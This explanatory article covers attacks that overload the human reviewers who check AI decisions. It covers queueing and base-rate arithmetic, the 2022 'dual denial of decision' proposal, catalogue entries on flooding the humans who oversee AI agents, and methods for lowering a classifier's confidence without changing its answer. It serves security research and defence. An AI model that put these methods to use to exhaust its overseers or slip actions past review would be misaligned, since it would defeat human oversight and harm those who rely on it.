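# Flooding human reviewers with inconclusive AI outputs: cognitive load and saturated attention as a security weakness

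## Doubtful machine outputs and the limits of human attention

Many organisations use software to settle the cases it can classify with confidence and pass the rest to a few people. Banks do this with payments, social networks with posts, and security teams with suspicious events on a computer network. An inconclusive output is a machine result that leaves a case open, such as a low-confidence classification, an ambiguous alarm, an unproven report or a request for approval. A referral (called deferral in the technical literature) is the step in which the system hands the case to a person, and the reviewer is whoever must then decide. Saturated attention occurs when referrals demand more attention than reviewers have, so that some cases get too little or none. Ordinary growth in traffic can cause it, and so can a flooding attack, in which an attacker deliberately sends reviewers more cases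 than they can examine.

A fraud reviewer at a bank, for example, might work through a list of payments that the software could neither clear nor block. Each entry shows the amount, the two accounts, some of the customer's history and a fraud score such as 0.73. The reviewer starts with the oldest entry and spends about six minutes on each one before releasing or stopping the payment, while new entries are added to the end of the list. Whether one person can do this job well depends on how fast the list grows and how many of its entries are really fraud.

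### From a score to a referral

The number comes from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, raw scores of 2 for "legitimate" and 1 for "fraudulent" become 0.73 and 0.27, while raw scores of 5 and 1 become 0.98 and 0.02. The larger number is the confidence score. The bank picks a threshold, such as 0.95, and lets the software act alone on payments whose confidence score is at least that high. A person reviews the rest.

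*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the justification for this rule to Chow's work of 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a referral carries a constant penalty c, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. A bank that considers a referral one twentieth as bad as a mistake therefore sets the threshold at 0.95. Mozannar and Sontag also take the expert's accuracy into account. They train the classifier together with a second function, the "rejector", which should refer a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. The payment that scored 0.73 should therefore go to a reviewer who judges 90% of such payments correctly, but not to one who judges only 70% correctly.

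For the free-text answers of language models, designers can count agreement instead. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the model answers the same question several times and the size of the largest group of matching answers sets the confidence level. Nine matching answers out of ten are a better sign than four out of ten, though a model can repeat the same mistake nine times. The system needs reviewers' verdicts to learn how often each level of agreement goes with a correct answer. It gets verdicts only for the cases it referred, and only after someone has worked through the queue, so a backlog also delays the corrections that would make the machine's confidence more informative.

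Small changes in the scores can mean large changes in human work. Suppose the bank processes 10,000 payments a day and 2% fall below the threshold. At six minutes each, those 200 referrals take 20 hours, which three people can cover in eight-hour shifts. If the share rises to 5%, perhaps because customers shop differently before a holiday, the reviewers have 500 cases, which take 50 hours and require seven people. A manager who watches only the share of payments the software settles alone might see little to worry about, because that figure has fallen only from 98% to 95%.

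Very large platforms have even less spare review capacity. According to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook handled 60 billion posts a month with about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is four million posts a month per reviewer, so a filter that referred one post in a thousand would give each reviewer 4,000 cases a month.

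### Why queues fail suddenly

Daily totals understate the difficulty, because cases arrive in bursts. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that A. K. Erlang founded in the early 1900s to size the Danish telephone system, describes what happens then. Its simplest model has one server, cases that arrive at random at an average rate λ, handling times that vary at random around an average, and a line that can grow without limit. If the server can finish μ cases an hour on average, the mean time a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

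1 / (μ − λ).

If our reviewer handles simpler payments that take five minutes on average, μ is 12 an hour. When 9 payments arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 20 minutes. At 11 an hour, it triples to an hour, and at 11.5 it is two hours. At 13 the formula no longer applies, because the reviewer falls behind by about one case an hour, or eight in a shift, for as long as that rate continues.

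The cause is the loss of idle time. At 9 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is free for a quarter of the time and can clear a burst soon after it arrives. At 11, the reviewer has only five free minutes an hour, and most of a burst is still waiting when the next one arrives. Green, in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, describes an "elbow" in the curve of delay against utilisation, the share of time that servers are busy. Past the elbow, even small increases in utilisation add a great deal of delay. More variable arrivals or handling times move the elbow to a lower utilisation, while a larger pool of servers moves it closer to full utilisation. A lone security analyst whose cases vary widely in difficulty therefore reaches the elbow at a lower utilisation than a larger team with more uniform cases.

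The formula describes long-run averages, which real reviewers may never reach because a shift ends or a colleague steps in. It also assumes that cases arrive independently of one another. Green considers this reasonable for an emergency room, except during events such as a flu outbreak. Real queues can also stay stable when demand exceeds capacity, because customers give up and leave. A referred payment cannot leave by itself, but the bank can let it expire, or the reviewer can spend two minutes on it when it needs six. Either way, the queue looks healthy again while cases go without proper examination.

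A fixed threshold does not reflect any of this. Lykouris and Weng describe the common practice in content moderation, where a platform removes posts whose estimated harm is above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. When borderline posts surge, the same thresholds send reviewers more than they can handle. The delay does harm because users keep viewing harmful posts that are waiting for review. Lykouris and Weng propose referring a post only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine, suitably weighted, exceeds the delay that reviewing it would impose on other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

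Saketos and colleagues derive the best referral threshold for a related problem. If c is the penalty for a wrong machine answer and M is the full penalty for one more referral, including the extra waiting it causes later, the system should refer a case when the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − M/c. With c at 10 and an empty queue, M might be 1, so the threshold is 0.9 and a case with a 73% chance of a correct machine answer goes to a person. If a long backlog raises M to 4, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the machine's answer to the same case stands. When the queue is full, the system refers nothing. In a test with medical exam questions and a small language model, Saketos and colleagues found that accounting for the queue gave no benefit as long as the experts finished each case before the next round, but a large benefit when cases began to pile up.

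These results concern algorithms and assume idealised experts. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, and Lykouris and Weng assume that human review reveals the true harm of a post. In both models, congestion delays decisions but doesn't impair the reviewers' judgement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) relaxes that assumption. Its model counts the cases a person has handled, lets their performance vary with the count, and places upper and lower bounds on their workload. The count rises by one with each referral and stays the same when the machine decides, so rest has no effect on the simulated reviewer. Real people recover to some degree, and they also tire for reasons that a count of cases doesn't capture.

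### Rare attacks and plentiful false alarms

Most of the cases in a long queue are usually not real threats, which makes the queue harder to justify. The reason is largely arithmetic. Axelsson (1999) worked through the arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for intrusion detection systems, which scan computer network activity and raise alarms for security staff to check.

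Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is an attack. A detector raises an alarm on 99% of attacks and on 1% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events there are 100 attacks, which produce 99 alarms, and 99,900 harmless events, which produce 999. The staff receive 1,098 alarms, and 99 of them are real. By Bayes' theorem,

P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

If one event in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events, only about 9% of its alarms are real. People who ignore how rare attacks are tend to guess a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

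Several percentages in the example are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that a detector or a person catches, here 99%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, here 9%. The false-alarm share is the proportion of all alarms that are false, here 91%. The false-positive rate is the proportion of harmless events that set off an alarm, here 1%. A vendor can truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate even though 91% of the alarms the customer's staff receive are false. Prevalence is the share of real threats among the cases a reviewer sees, so for someone who checks every alarm from this detector, it equals the detector's precision of 9%. A reviewer's own sensitivity is the share of the real threats before them that they act on, and their precision is the share of the cases they act on that are real.

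Axelsson's own figures are worse. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each touch ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, by his estimate, the staff would get around 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms would be real. He considered these inputs reasonable but called for measurements to replace them. The exact values don't matter much as long as harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, because the share of alarms that are real then depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

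Axelsson also guessed that if only a small share of alarms were real, the security officer would quickly learn to ignore all of them, even with enough time to investigate each one. Calculation cannot establish this psychological claim, and Axelsson listed the false-alarm rate that a person can cope with among the open questions.

### What one case demands

A single case can be hard to review even when no others are waiting. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed for education, distinguishes working memory, which processes information but holds little, from long-term memory, which stores knowledge as schemas. Schemas are organised patterns that let an experienced person treat many details as one thing. An analyst who has seen a hundred stolen-card cases recognises at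 a glance the combination of a new device, a small test purchase and a large transfer, while a newcomer has to weigh the details one by one.

Sweller distinguished three kinds of cognitive load. *What does germane load mean?* explains that intrinsic load belongs to the task itself and grows with the number of elements a person must process and how much they affect one another. Chemical symbols in a list barely affect one another, since each can be learned by itself. The details of a doubtful payment affect one another much more, because the foreign address matters only in light of the customer's travel, and the amount only in light of earlier purchases. Extraneous load is the effort of filtering out what doesn't matter. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, which applies the theory to doctors, gives the example of distracting details in a patient's history. A cluttered alarm screen imposes the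 same kind of load. Germane load is the effort that goes into building and refining schemas, such as learning what a new type of fraud looks like.

Researchers dispute whether this last kind, germane load, is separate at all. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* treats total load as the sum of intrinsic and extraneous load, and quotes Slava Kalyuga's view that germane load as traditionally defined is practically the same as intrinsic load. The dispute changes little for review work, because two implications hold either way. First, the cases a classifier refers are likely to be harder than average for people too, at least where its output is uncertain because the evidence itself is mixed, so it is risky to estimate review times from ordinary cases. Second, a better-designed screen can reduce extraneous load but not the difficulty of the case itself.

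Cognitive load theory grew out of research on learning, and by itself it doesn't predict how many cases per hour a reviewer can handle. Cognitive load is the demand of a single task, while attention is saturated when the total demand uses up all the attention a person has. A thousand trivial cases due before lunch can therefore saturate a reviewer's attention, even though one very demanding case may not if the whole afternoon is free for it.

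### Four causes of reviewer error

When a reviewer lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank's records show only the wrong decision, not its cause. Such errors have at least four possible causes, which need different remedies, but people often call them all "fatigue".

One is volume. When too many cases arrive per hour, the reviewer skims or skips some, including cases they would have judged correctly with six quiet minutes. More staff or fewer referrals should reduce the errors. The queue formula applies only to this one of the four, and it gives delays, from which one still has to infer errors.

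Reviewers can learn to distrust alarms even when they have few to check. Someone who has checked fifty alarms and found only harmless events has some reason to expect the same of the next one, even if it is the only alarm that day. Layman and Roden review earlier studies of false alarms in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). In several experiments, operators who were told that an alarm system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time complied with its alarms at roughly those rates. Other studies found that people responded more slowly to unreliable systems because they took time to verify each alarm. When the system gave them too little information to do so, they tended towards obeying every alarm or ignoring every alarm. Alert fatigue, the weaker response to alarms that follows long exposure to mostly false or trivial ones, overlaps heavily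 with this learned distrust. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because they would soon learn to distrust the same alarms.

A reviewer who trusts the system and has time to spare can still miss threats because they are rare. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which participants became worse at spotting malicious emails as the share of such emails fell. They also cite work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real, then tested both on a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on 52% caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms. This may be because people who rarely see a real threat never form a good idea of what one looks like.

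Psychologists also study a related effect called the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. Breaks or shorter shifts are the natural countermeasure. Low prevalence, by contrast, can hurt detection from the first minute. Planting known test cases among the real ones would address low prevalence, but reviewing them takes some of the attention that the measure is supposed to protect.

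Automation bias, the opposite of distrust, means accepting the machine's suggestion without checking it. A referral often arrives with a provisional label, such as "probably legitimate, 0.73", and a reviewer who just confirms the label adds nothing to the classifier's judgement. The bank then has human approval for a decision the machine made, and its records may even show excellent agreement between reviewer and classifier. Hiding the label until the reviewer has decided would remove that temptation, but it would not help a reviewer who has stopped believing the alarms.

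These causes can reinforce one another. A crowded queue gives reviewers a reason to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an alert is always false or that the machine is probably right. Their choice of shortcut may depend on what the machine suggests and how often it has been wrong, so we can't assume that a finding about distrust among security analysts also applies to doctors who see a computer's diagnosis. A flood of harmless cases makes the causes even harder to separate, because it raises the number of cases per hour, lowers prevalence and increases the share of false alarms all at once. Researchers have to hold some of these factors fixed to measure the effects of the others.

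### An attacker at the other end of the queue

The doubtful cases so far have come from holidays, chance and imperfect detectors. Axelsson mentions, in a footnote, an old piece of advice in security circles that a burglar should defeat an electronic alarm system in the daytime, when the staff have grown used to false alarms. An attacker who can set off the alarms can wear down the guards' attention deliberately instead of waiting for it to lapse.

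Many review systems accept posts, payments or reports from anyone, and someone who learns roughly where the threshold lies can try to submit cases that fall just short of it. This attacker needs only an inconclusive output from the classifier, whereas ordinary evasion requires a confident wrong answer. Researchers proposed this kind of attack on teams of humans and AI systems in 2022. At six minutes per case, 300 doubtful payments take the bank 30 hours to review, and producing them may take the attacker almost no time or money. If the reviewer already receives 9 cases an hour and can finish 12, four more an hour make the queue grow without end. In the intrusion example, 1,098 extra false alarms would cut the share of real ones from 9% to 4.5%.

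Adjusting the threshold to the backlog gives only partial relief. If the threshold is fixed, the flood reaches the reviewers, and a real fraud waits behind the decoys or gets a hurried look. If the threshold drops as the queue fills, the software stops referring some cases it would normally refer, and the attacker's one important payment may go through on the machine's doubtful judgement. Saketos and colleagues prove their guarantees for queries that arrive independently from a fixed distribution, an assumption that fits many customers fairly well but describes an adversary poorly. An overloaded review desk becomes a security weakness because an attacker may be able to choose how many doubtful cases arrive, and can time them to suit the one case that matters.

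## The 2022 proposal of an attack that exhausts reviewers

In December 2022, eight researchers from universities in Australia and Denmark named the attack on the review queue a dual denial of decision attack, or DDoD, because it is meant to exhaust both a machine and the people who work with it (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022). Their article, *DDoD*, which the magazine *IEEE Pervasive Computing* published in February 2023, defines the attack, describes how it might occur in six settings and suggests defences, but reports no experiment.

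### The sponge attack as a model

Most research on attacks against classifiers is about making them give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, such as faint noise on an image, that makes a classifier put it in the wrong category. In a sponge attack, the attacker instead sends inputs that force the model to do far more calculations or memory accesses than usual, so each answer takes more time and electricity. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced sponge attacks in 2021, tried one on Microsoft Azure's translation service. According to Tag and colleagues, the response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

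An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a system with requests, and a cap on requests per user can limit it. A sponge attack needs no extra requests, so it gets past the cap. It can also be hard to see. Boucher and colleagues hid such attacks in text that looks normal to a person but contains invisible characters, or a Cyrillic "А" in place of the Latin one.

Tag and colleagues apply the idea to people. Their attacker changes an input just enough to lower the classifier's confidence, without causing a misclassification, so that the system asks a person to decide. In the payment example, the raw scores are 5 for "legitimate" and 1 for "fraudulent", and the bank's software clears the payment with a confidence of 0.98. An attacker would have to lower the first score by more than 4 to make the software classify the payment as fraudulent. If the bank's threshold is 0.95, lowering the score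 by about 1.1 is enough to send the payment to a reviewer. Attackers can change the scores only by changing the payment, and how reliably they can lower a classifier's confidence this way is a separate technical question.

Inconclusive output may also affect the reviewer's judgement. Tag and colleagues give the example of a doctor who becomes less sure after seeing a normally dependable diagnostic system give an uncertain result. People would adopt the system's uncertainty, rather than its answer as in automation bias, and might order tests or call in colleagues for a case they could have settled alone.

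This mechanism does not fully justify the word "dual", because a low-confidence input takes up a reviewer's time but need not require extra computing. To exhaust both the reviewer and the machine, an attacker would need inputs that take a lot of computing and also leave the machine with low confidence. Tag and colleagues write that it remains to be verified whether anyone can craft inputs that influence the machine and the person at once.

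The comparison with sponges suggests a second way to overload people, by making each case slower to judge. By the queue formula, if cases keep arriving at 9 per hour and the average handling time rises from five minutes to six, the average time from arrival to decision triples from 20 minutes to an hour.

### Why the attack aims at teams where a person decides

Tag and colleagues sort human-AI teams by who makes the final decision and by whether the partnership consists of monitoring or instruction. They arrive at four kinds:

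- People supervise computers, as in content moderation and at passport control.
- Computers supervise people, as antivirus software and driving safety systems do.
- People control computers, as when they drive a car or fly a drone remotely.
- Computers control people, as when software tells a warehouse worker which item to fetch next.

The article focuses on teams in which a machine assists and a person makes the final decision, because an organisation can easily add computing power but not people. A bank can rent another server within minutes but might need months to find and train four more fraud reviewers.

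Researchers had recommended such teams as a safeguard against what they call the control problem, in which a human operator grows complacent or relies too much on a machine and so fails to notice that it is malfunctioning. If Tag and colleagues are right, adding a person to catch the machine's errors also gives attackers another target.

### Passport control and emergency loans

One of the six scenarios takes place at an airport. Automated gates check whether a passport is genuine, read its chip and compare the traveller's face with the biometric data. If any check is inconclusive, an officer takes over. The camera also captures whatever is behind the traveller, so an attacker could hijack an advertising screen in the hall, or buy time on it, and display patterns that disrupt the face comparison.

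The article gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how little disturbance the attacker might need. Suppose 600 travellers an hour use the gates and 2% of them, or 12, need an officer. One officer who takes three minutes per traveller can see 20 an hour and easily keeps up. If the screen raises the share to 5%, 30 travellers an hour need the officer, and the line grows by ten every hour. The number of people at the gates hasn't changed, and all of them are honest travellers who don't know they are part of an attack.

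Each of these cases may be easy, since the officer only has to compare a face with a photograph, but together they saturate the officer's attention. Tag and colleagues emphasise the indirect harm, as the backlog draws security staff away from other sensitive areas and the delay puts passengers and staff under stress. The scenario depends on the background affecting the comparison, so a gate that first crops the image to the face would leave the attacker much less to exploit.

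The other scenario concerns a loan programme after an environmental disaster. A classifier checks the applications, and human experts make the final decision or handle applicants whose eligibility is uncertain. An attacker puts keywords associated with risk into applications, which makes the classifier less certain and sends more applications to the experts. Legitimate applicants have to wait, and some may start to look questionable themselves.

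Suppose the experts can decide 100 doubtful applications a day and normally receive 80. If an attacker adds 60 fake ones a day, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 400 applications, or four days' work, after ten working days. A family that applies at that point waits four days longer for money it may need for shelter, even if the experts make no mistakes. Unlike the attacker at the airport, this one has to submit every fake application, and the programme could make that harder by verifying identities before anyone reads the file.

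The remaining scenarios involve a medical imaging system, traffic cameras that can't read license plates with stickers on them, cars that keep handing control back to the driver, and a shopping site that recommends nearly identical products. They don't all fit the definition. The medical attack includes highlighting the wrong part of an image, which is a wrong output rather than an inconclusive one. The shopping attack requires the attacker to have already compromised the recommendation system, and it doesn't refer any cases to the shopper, who had to choose a product anyway.

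### From heavy load to mistakes

The harm in *DDoD* starts with unclear cases that demand a lot of mental effort, which raises cognitive load and saturates attention. People in this state perform worse, make more mistakes and become easier targets for other attacks. Some of these steps have better support than others.

Tag and colleagues draw on Sweller's theory of cognitive load and suggest that an attacker could raise any of its three kinds of load. For example, a fake payment with many interrelated oddities would raise intrinsic load, and one with pages of irrelevant history would raise extraneous load. The theory makes it plausible that such cases are tiring to judge, but it can't predict how many a reviewer can handle.

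The 2022 proposal supports its claim that performance declines over time with a 2020 article by Montañez, Golob and Xu on the psychology of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. It cites the article for the finding that performance drops significantly during tasks that last 30 to 60 minutes. This supports the claim that reviewers tire, but fraud reviewers normally work for more than an hour a day. For the attack to matter here, doubtful cases would have to tire people faster than ordinary ones do, and a general figure for long tasks doesn't show this.

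Tag and colleagues expect sudden changes in workload to cause acute stress, which draws attention to its source and leaves less for everything else. But they also point out that short bursts of stress can heighten attention. A ten-minute flood might therefore make some reviewers more attentive, even if an afternoon of flooding wears them down.

The last step, greater exposure to other attacks, matters most for security because it would let a thief profit from the flood. When Tag and colleagues first make this claim, they cite only a 1994 article by Sweller on learning difficulty and instructional design, a subject far from fraud. They later cite Montañez and colleagues for the broader point that high load, stress and poor vigilance make people more susceptible to attacks. That citation is more relevant, but it does not establish whether a flood of inconclusive outputs puts reviewers in this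 state. Evidence about real second attacks has to come from other sources.

The first question for future research listed in the 2022 proposal is to what extent, if at all, human-AI teams are vulnerable to the attack. The list also includes how decisions that people make under attack affect the machine. This could matter a great deal in systems that learn from reviewers' verdicts, since rushed verdicts could make the classifier worse later.

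A diagram in the 2022 version by Tag and colleagues lists measurable effects, including worse decisions, slower responses and more misclassification. To test for these fairly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same frauds and the same total number of cases, filling the remainder with ambiguous decoys for one group and clearly harmless cases for the other. If the group with the decoys missed more frauds, the ambiguity would be the cause. If one group received more cases than the other, volume alone could explain the result.

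### Later experiments on related attacks

Four years later, no published experiment seems to have exposed reviewers to such a flood. *Position* (2025) calls the role of people in attacks on human-AI decisions significantly underexplored. It criticises earlier work for testing separately whether an input can fool the machine and whether it can fool a hurried person, as if people decided without regard to the machine's prediction. In a DDoD attack, the two decisions are linked because the machine's uncertainty is why the person has to decide.

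The closest experiments test AI systems that are wrong rather than unsure. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), people worked with an AI system on a drone task in virtual reality. When the system gave consistently wrong guidance under high workload, the majority vote of eight people was right only 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The paper attributes this to automation bias, which is consistent with the result because people who follow wrong advice would do worse than chance. A system under a DDoD attack gives less definite advice, so the figure can't be applied to such attacks.

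*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes attacks in which an AI teammate learns to mislead a group that answers questions together. Accuracy was 63% on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, and participants gave the AI more weight when the question was hard. If the cases a classifier refers to reviewers because it is unsure are often hard for people too, reviewers may rely on it most when it can help least. The experiment can't show whether they would still do so when they can see its low confidence.

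### Measuring the reviewer

Tag and colleagues want organisations to monitor their people as well as their computers. An operator can detect a sponge attack from unusual use of computing resources, and they propose detecting a DDoD attack similarly, by measuring how much attention the reviewer has left. Sensors in the room or on the body would estimate cognitive load, attention and stress in real time. When load became too high, the system would hold back interruptions or give the reviewer more help from the AI.

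The drone experiment in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* lends some support to the idea that such signals carry useful information. When the AI was wrong, a method that combined the participants' brain signals instead of their votes reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for the majority vote and 82.6% for the best individual. This shows that brain signals can improve a group's decision, but detecting when one reviewer is overloaded is a different task. A load sensor would also have trouble distinguishing an attack from an ordinary rise in workload, such as on the day before a holiday.

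More help from the AI could make things worse. The attack works by making the classifier unsure, so the extra help might come from the system under attack, when the reviewer is least able to check it. Explanations of the machine's output have a similar drawback because, as Tag and colleagues acknowledge, they interrupt people and take time and mental energy to read.

A less intrusive defence is to monitor the reviewer's decisions. A history of past decisions can reveal unusual ones, which may point to an attack. The system can also mix in cases with known answers. Companies that pay many people online for small tasks use such "golden questions" to check the quality of their work, and Tag and colleagues suggest using them to test whether a reviewer is still performing well.

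Known-answer checks are informative only in large numbers. At six minutes a case, a reviewer handles 80 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose five of them are checks, and the reviewer's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. The reviewer would still get at least four of the five right about 53% of the time, so the test would miss the decline more often than not. Twenty checks would be much more reliable, but they would take two hours, a quarter of the shift, which the reviewer can't spare during a flood. The operator could pool results across a large team, which would show that reviewers as a group were struggling, but not which ones.

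All of these measures place the reviewer under surveillance. The paper itself raises the objection that the machine would be monitoring the person who is supposed to have the final say over it. The paper's main concern is when the system should interrupt and how it should tell the reviewer about its state. An employee might worry more about who else sees the readings. An employer could use a record of stress and lapses in attention to judge performance or decide whom to dismiss, and reviewers who know this have a reason to hide that they are overloaded. Golden questions don't require body data, but they still test people without telling them which cases are tests.

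### Entries in security catalogues

The idea of wasting reviewers' time was already in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems when Tag and colleagues wrote their article. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue, which is called ATLAS. *ATLAS* (2026) lists 13 May 2021 as the creation date of technique AML.T0046, "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data". Chaff is metal strips that military aircraft release to fill radar screens with false echoes. In the AI version, an attacker sends data that sets off many detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them.

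The chaff attack and the DDoD attack overload the same people in different ways. Chaff makes the machine report things that aren't there, possibly with high confidence, while a DDoD attack makes its outputs uncertain. The difference may be small for the analyst's workload, but it matters for defence. A bank could cut doubtful referrals by lowering its confidence threshold, but this would not reduce confident false alarms.

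MITRE later widened the entry to cover AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can make an agent produce large numbers of minor events that someone has to audit, or actions that require human approval. The change fits a broader expansion of ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and extended the coverage of agents.

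An entry in ATLAS shows that security specialists take an attack seriously enough to name and number it, which helps organisations plan for it. It doesn't show whether anyone has carried out the attack, which MITRE records with a separate maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it against an AI system.

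AML.T0046 has the lowest label, "feasible", and its list of references is empty. Readers therefore can't check which research MITRE had in mind, or whether that research measured an effect on analysts or only a rise in detections. The label also covers the whole entry, including the newer part about agents. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to countermeasures through the files, network traffic and other digital objects they involve. Its page for AML.T0046, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, lists no such objects yet, so it offers no countermeasures.

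OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, gives a more detailed account in *Agentic AI* (2025), which lists 17 threats to systems built from AI agents. The tenth, T10, is "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". Attackers send a system's human overseers so many requests to intervene that the overseers approve things hastily and with less scrutiny.

OWASP illustrates T10 with three short scenarios. In the first, an attacker floods reviewers with tasks, complex decisions and artificial deadlines. In the second, the attacker manipulates the screen on which people review the agent's actions and hides important information. In the third, the attacker slowly introduces inconsistencies until people no longer know when to trust the system. Tag and colleagues feared a similar loss of trust from a stream of low-confidence results. OWASP cites no real case in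 any of the three scenarios, although for another threat, compromised software components, it describes how an attacker planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's Q coding assistant.

OWASP focuses more than Tag and colleagues on managing the queue and less on measuring the reviewer. It recommends ranking requests by risk, approving low-risk ones automatically, spreading the work across reviewers and limiting how many notifications an agent can send. These steps don't require body sensors, but an attacker can adapt to them. Automatic approval gives an attacker a reason to make a harmful action look low-risk. If an agent can send at most 20 requests an hour, an attacker who can trigger 20 pointless ones uses up the limit, and the agent must then hold any genuine request until the next hour or act without human review.

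## Attacks that lower a classifier's confidence

The attack that Tag and colleagues proposed in 2022 requires an attacker to make a classifier unsure without making it wrong. Researchers have studied this step more closely than the effect on human reviewers. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier's confidence scores unreliable without changing its answers, and similar changes can steer cases towards a particular expert. In most of the experiments, the attacker can edit the exact numbers fed to the classifier, which is much easier than showing a pattern to a camera in an airport hall.

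### What the attacker tries to achieve

A classifier reads its input as a list of numbers, x, such as the colour values of every pixel in a picture. The attacker looks for a change δ to those numbers that solves this problem:

maximise U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x).

U is the model's uncertainty, and ŷ is the category it predicts. The first condition limits the change to a small budget, ε, so that a person is unlikely to notice it. With a budget of 8/255, a common choice in image research, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second condition keeps the predicted category the same.

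One simple measure of uncertainty is one minus the confidence score. Another is entropy, which is zero when the model gives one category all the probability and largest when it gives every category the same probability. With two categories, the maximum is 0.69. The payment that the bank's software cleared, with raw scores of 5 and 1, has an entropy of 0.09, and the doubtful payment, with scores of 2 and 1, has an entropy of 0.58.

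An ordinary adversarial attack has to change an input enough to cross the decision boundary, where two categories score equally. An attack on confidence can change the input much less, because it only has to lower the score below the threshold for referral to a human reviewer.

### Ruining the order of the scores

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that a small change to an image can disrupt a classifier's confidence estimate. They attacked five well-known image classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

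Galil and El-Yaniv attacked selective prediction, in which a user accepts the answers a model is most confident about and treats the rest differently, for example by asking an expert. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Selective risk normally falls as coverage falls. Their attack reversed this by lowering the model's confidence when it was right and raising it when it was wrong.

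One of the five classifiers, EfficientNetB0, got 77.67% of the pictures right with or without the attack. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 6.9% on the original pictures. This rose to 55% when an attacker who knew the model's inner workings changed colour values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than one of the 255 steps. Under attack, almost all of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong.

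Attackers who could see only the model's labels did less damage. Galil and El-Yaniv simulated them by working out the changes on ten versions of another network, ResNet50, and applying them to EfficientNetB0. The average risk rose to 18.5% with the same budget and to 30% with a budget ten times as large. When the target was also a ResNet50, the smaller budget raised the risk to 44%, so an attacker gains a lot by correctly guessing the target's type of network. Some of the other budgets they tried were too small to matter much in practice. For example, a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would usually round it away.

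Figures in the same paper show what this attack could do to a reviewer's queue. SelectiveNet is a type of network that learns which cases to decline. Galil and El-Yaniv trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. At a coverage of 77.8%, 0.67% of its accepted answers were wrong. Under attack, up to 8.29% were wrong at the same coverage.

In a batch of 10,000 pictures, this network gets 646 wrong. Without an attack, about 52 of those errors are among the 7,780 pictures it answers, and the other 594 are among the 2,220 it declines, so a reviewer would find a machine error in roughly 27% of the declined pictures. Under attack, about 645 of the errors are among the accepted answers, and a reviewer who checked all 2,220 declined pictures would find about one. The queue is no longer than before, because the comparison holds coverage fixed, but almost all the work in it is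 pointless. The low prevalence of errors can also make reviewers more likely to miss them.

With a fixed threshold, the queue would probably grow too, since most answers are correct and the attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct ones. Galil and El-Yaniv did not report how much it would grow. They acknowledged that their attacker has to know the right answers or have another model that can guess them well. An attacker who only wants to fill a queue has an easier task, because lowering the model's confidence in every answer doesn't require knowing the right ones.

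### Two directions of attack

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) named overconfidence and underconfidence attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. An overconfidence attack lowers the model's uncertainty, so that people trust answers they should have checked. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that people check or disregard answers they could have trusted. In computer security terms, the first damages a system's integrity and the second its availability. In their example, an attacker inflates a medical system's uncertainty about tumours, which creates unnecessary work for the person evaluating them.

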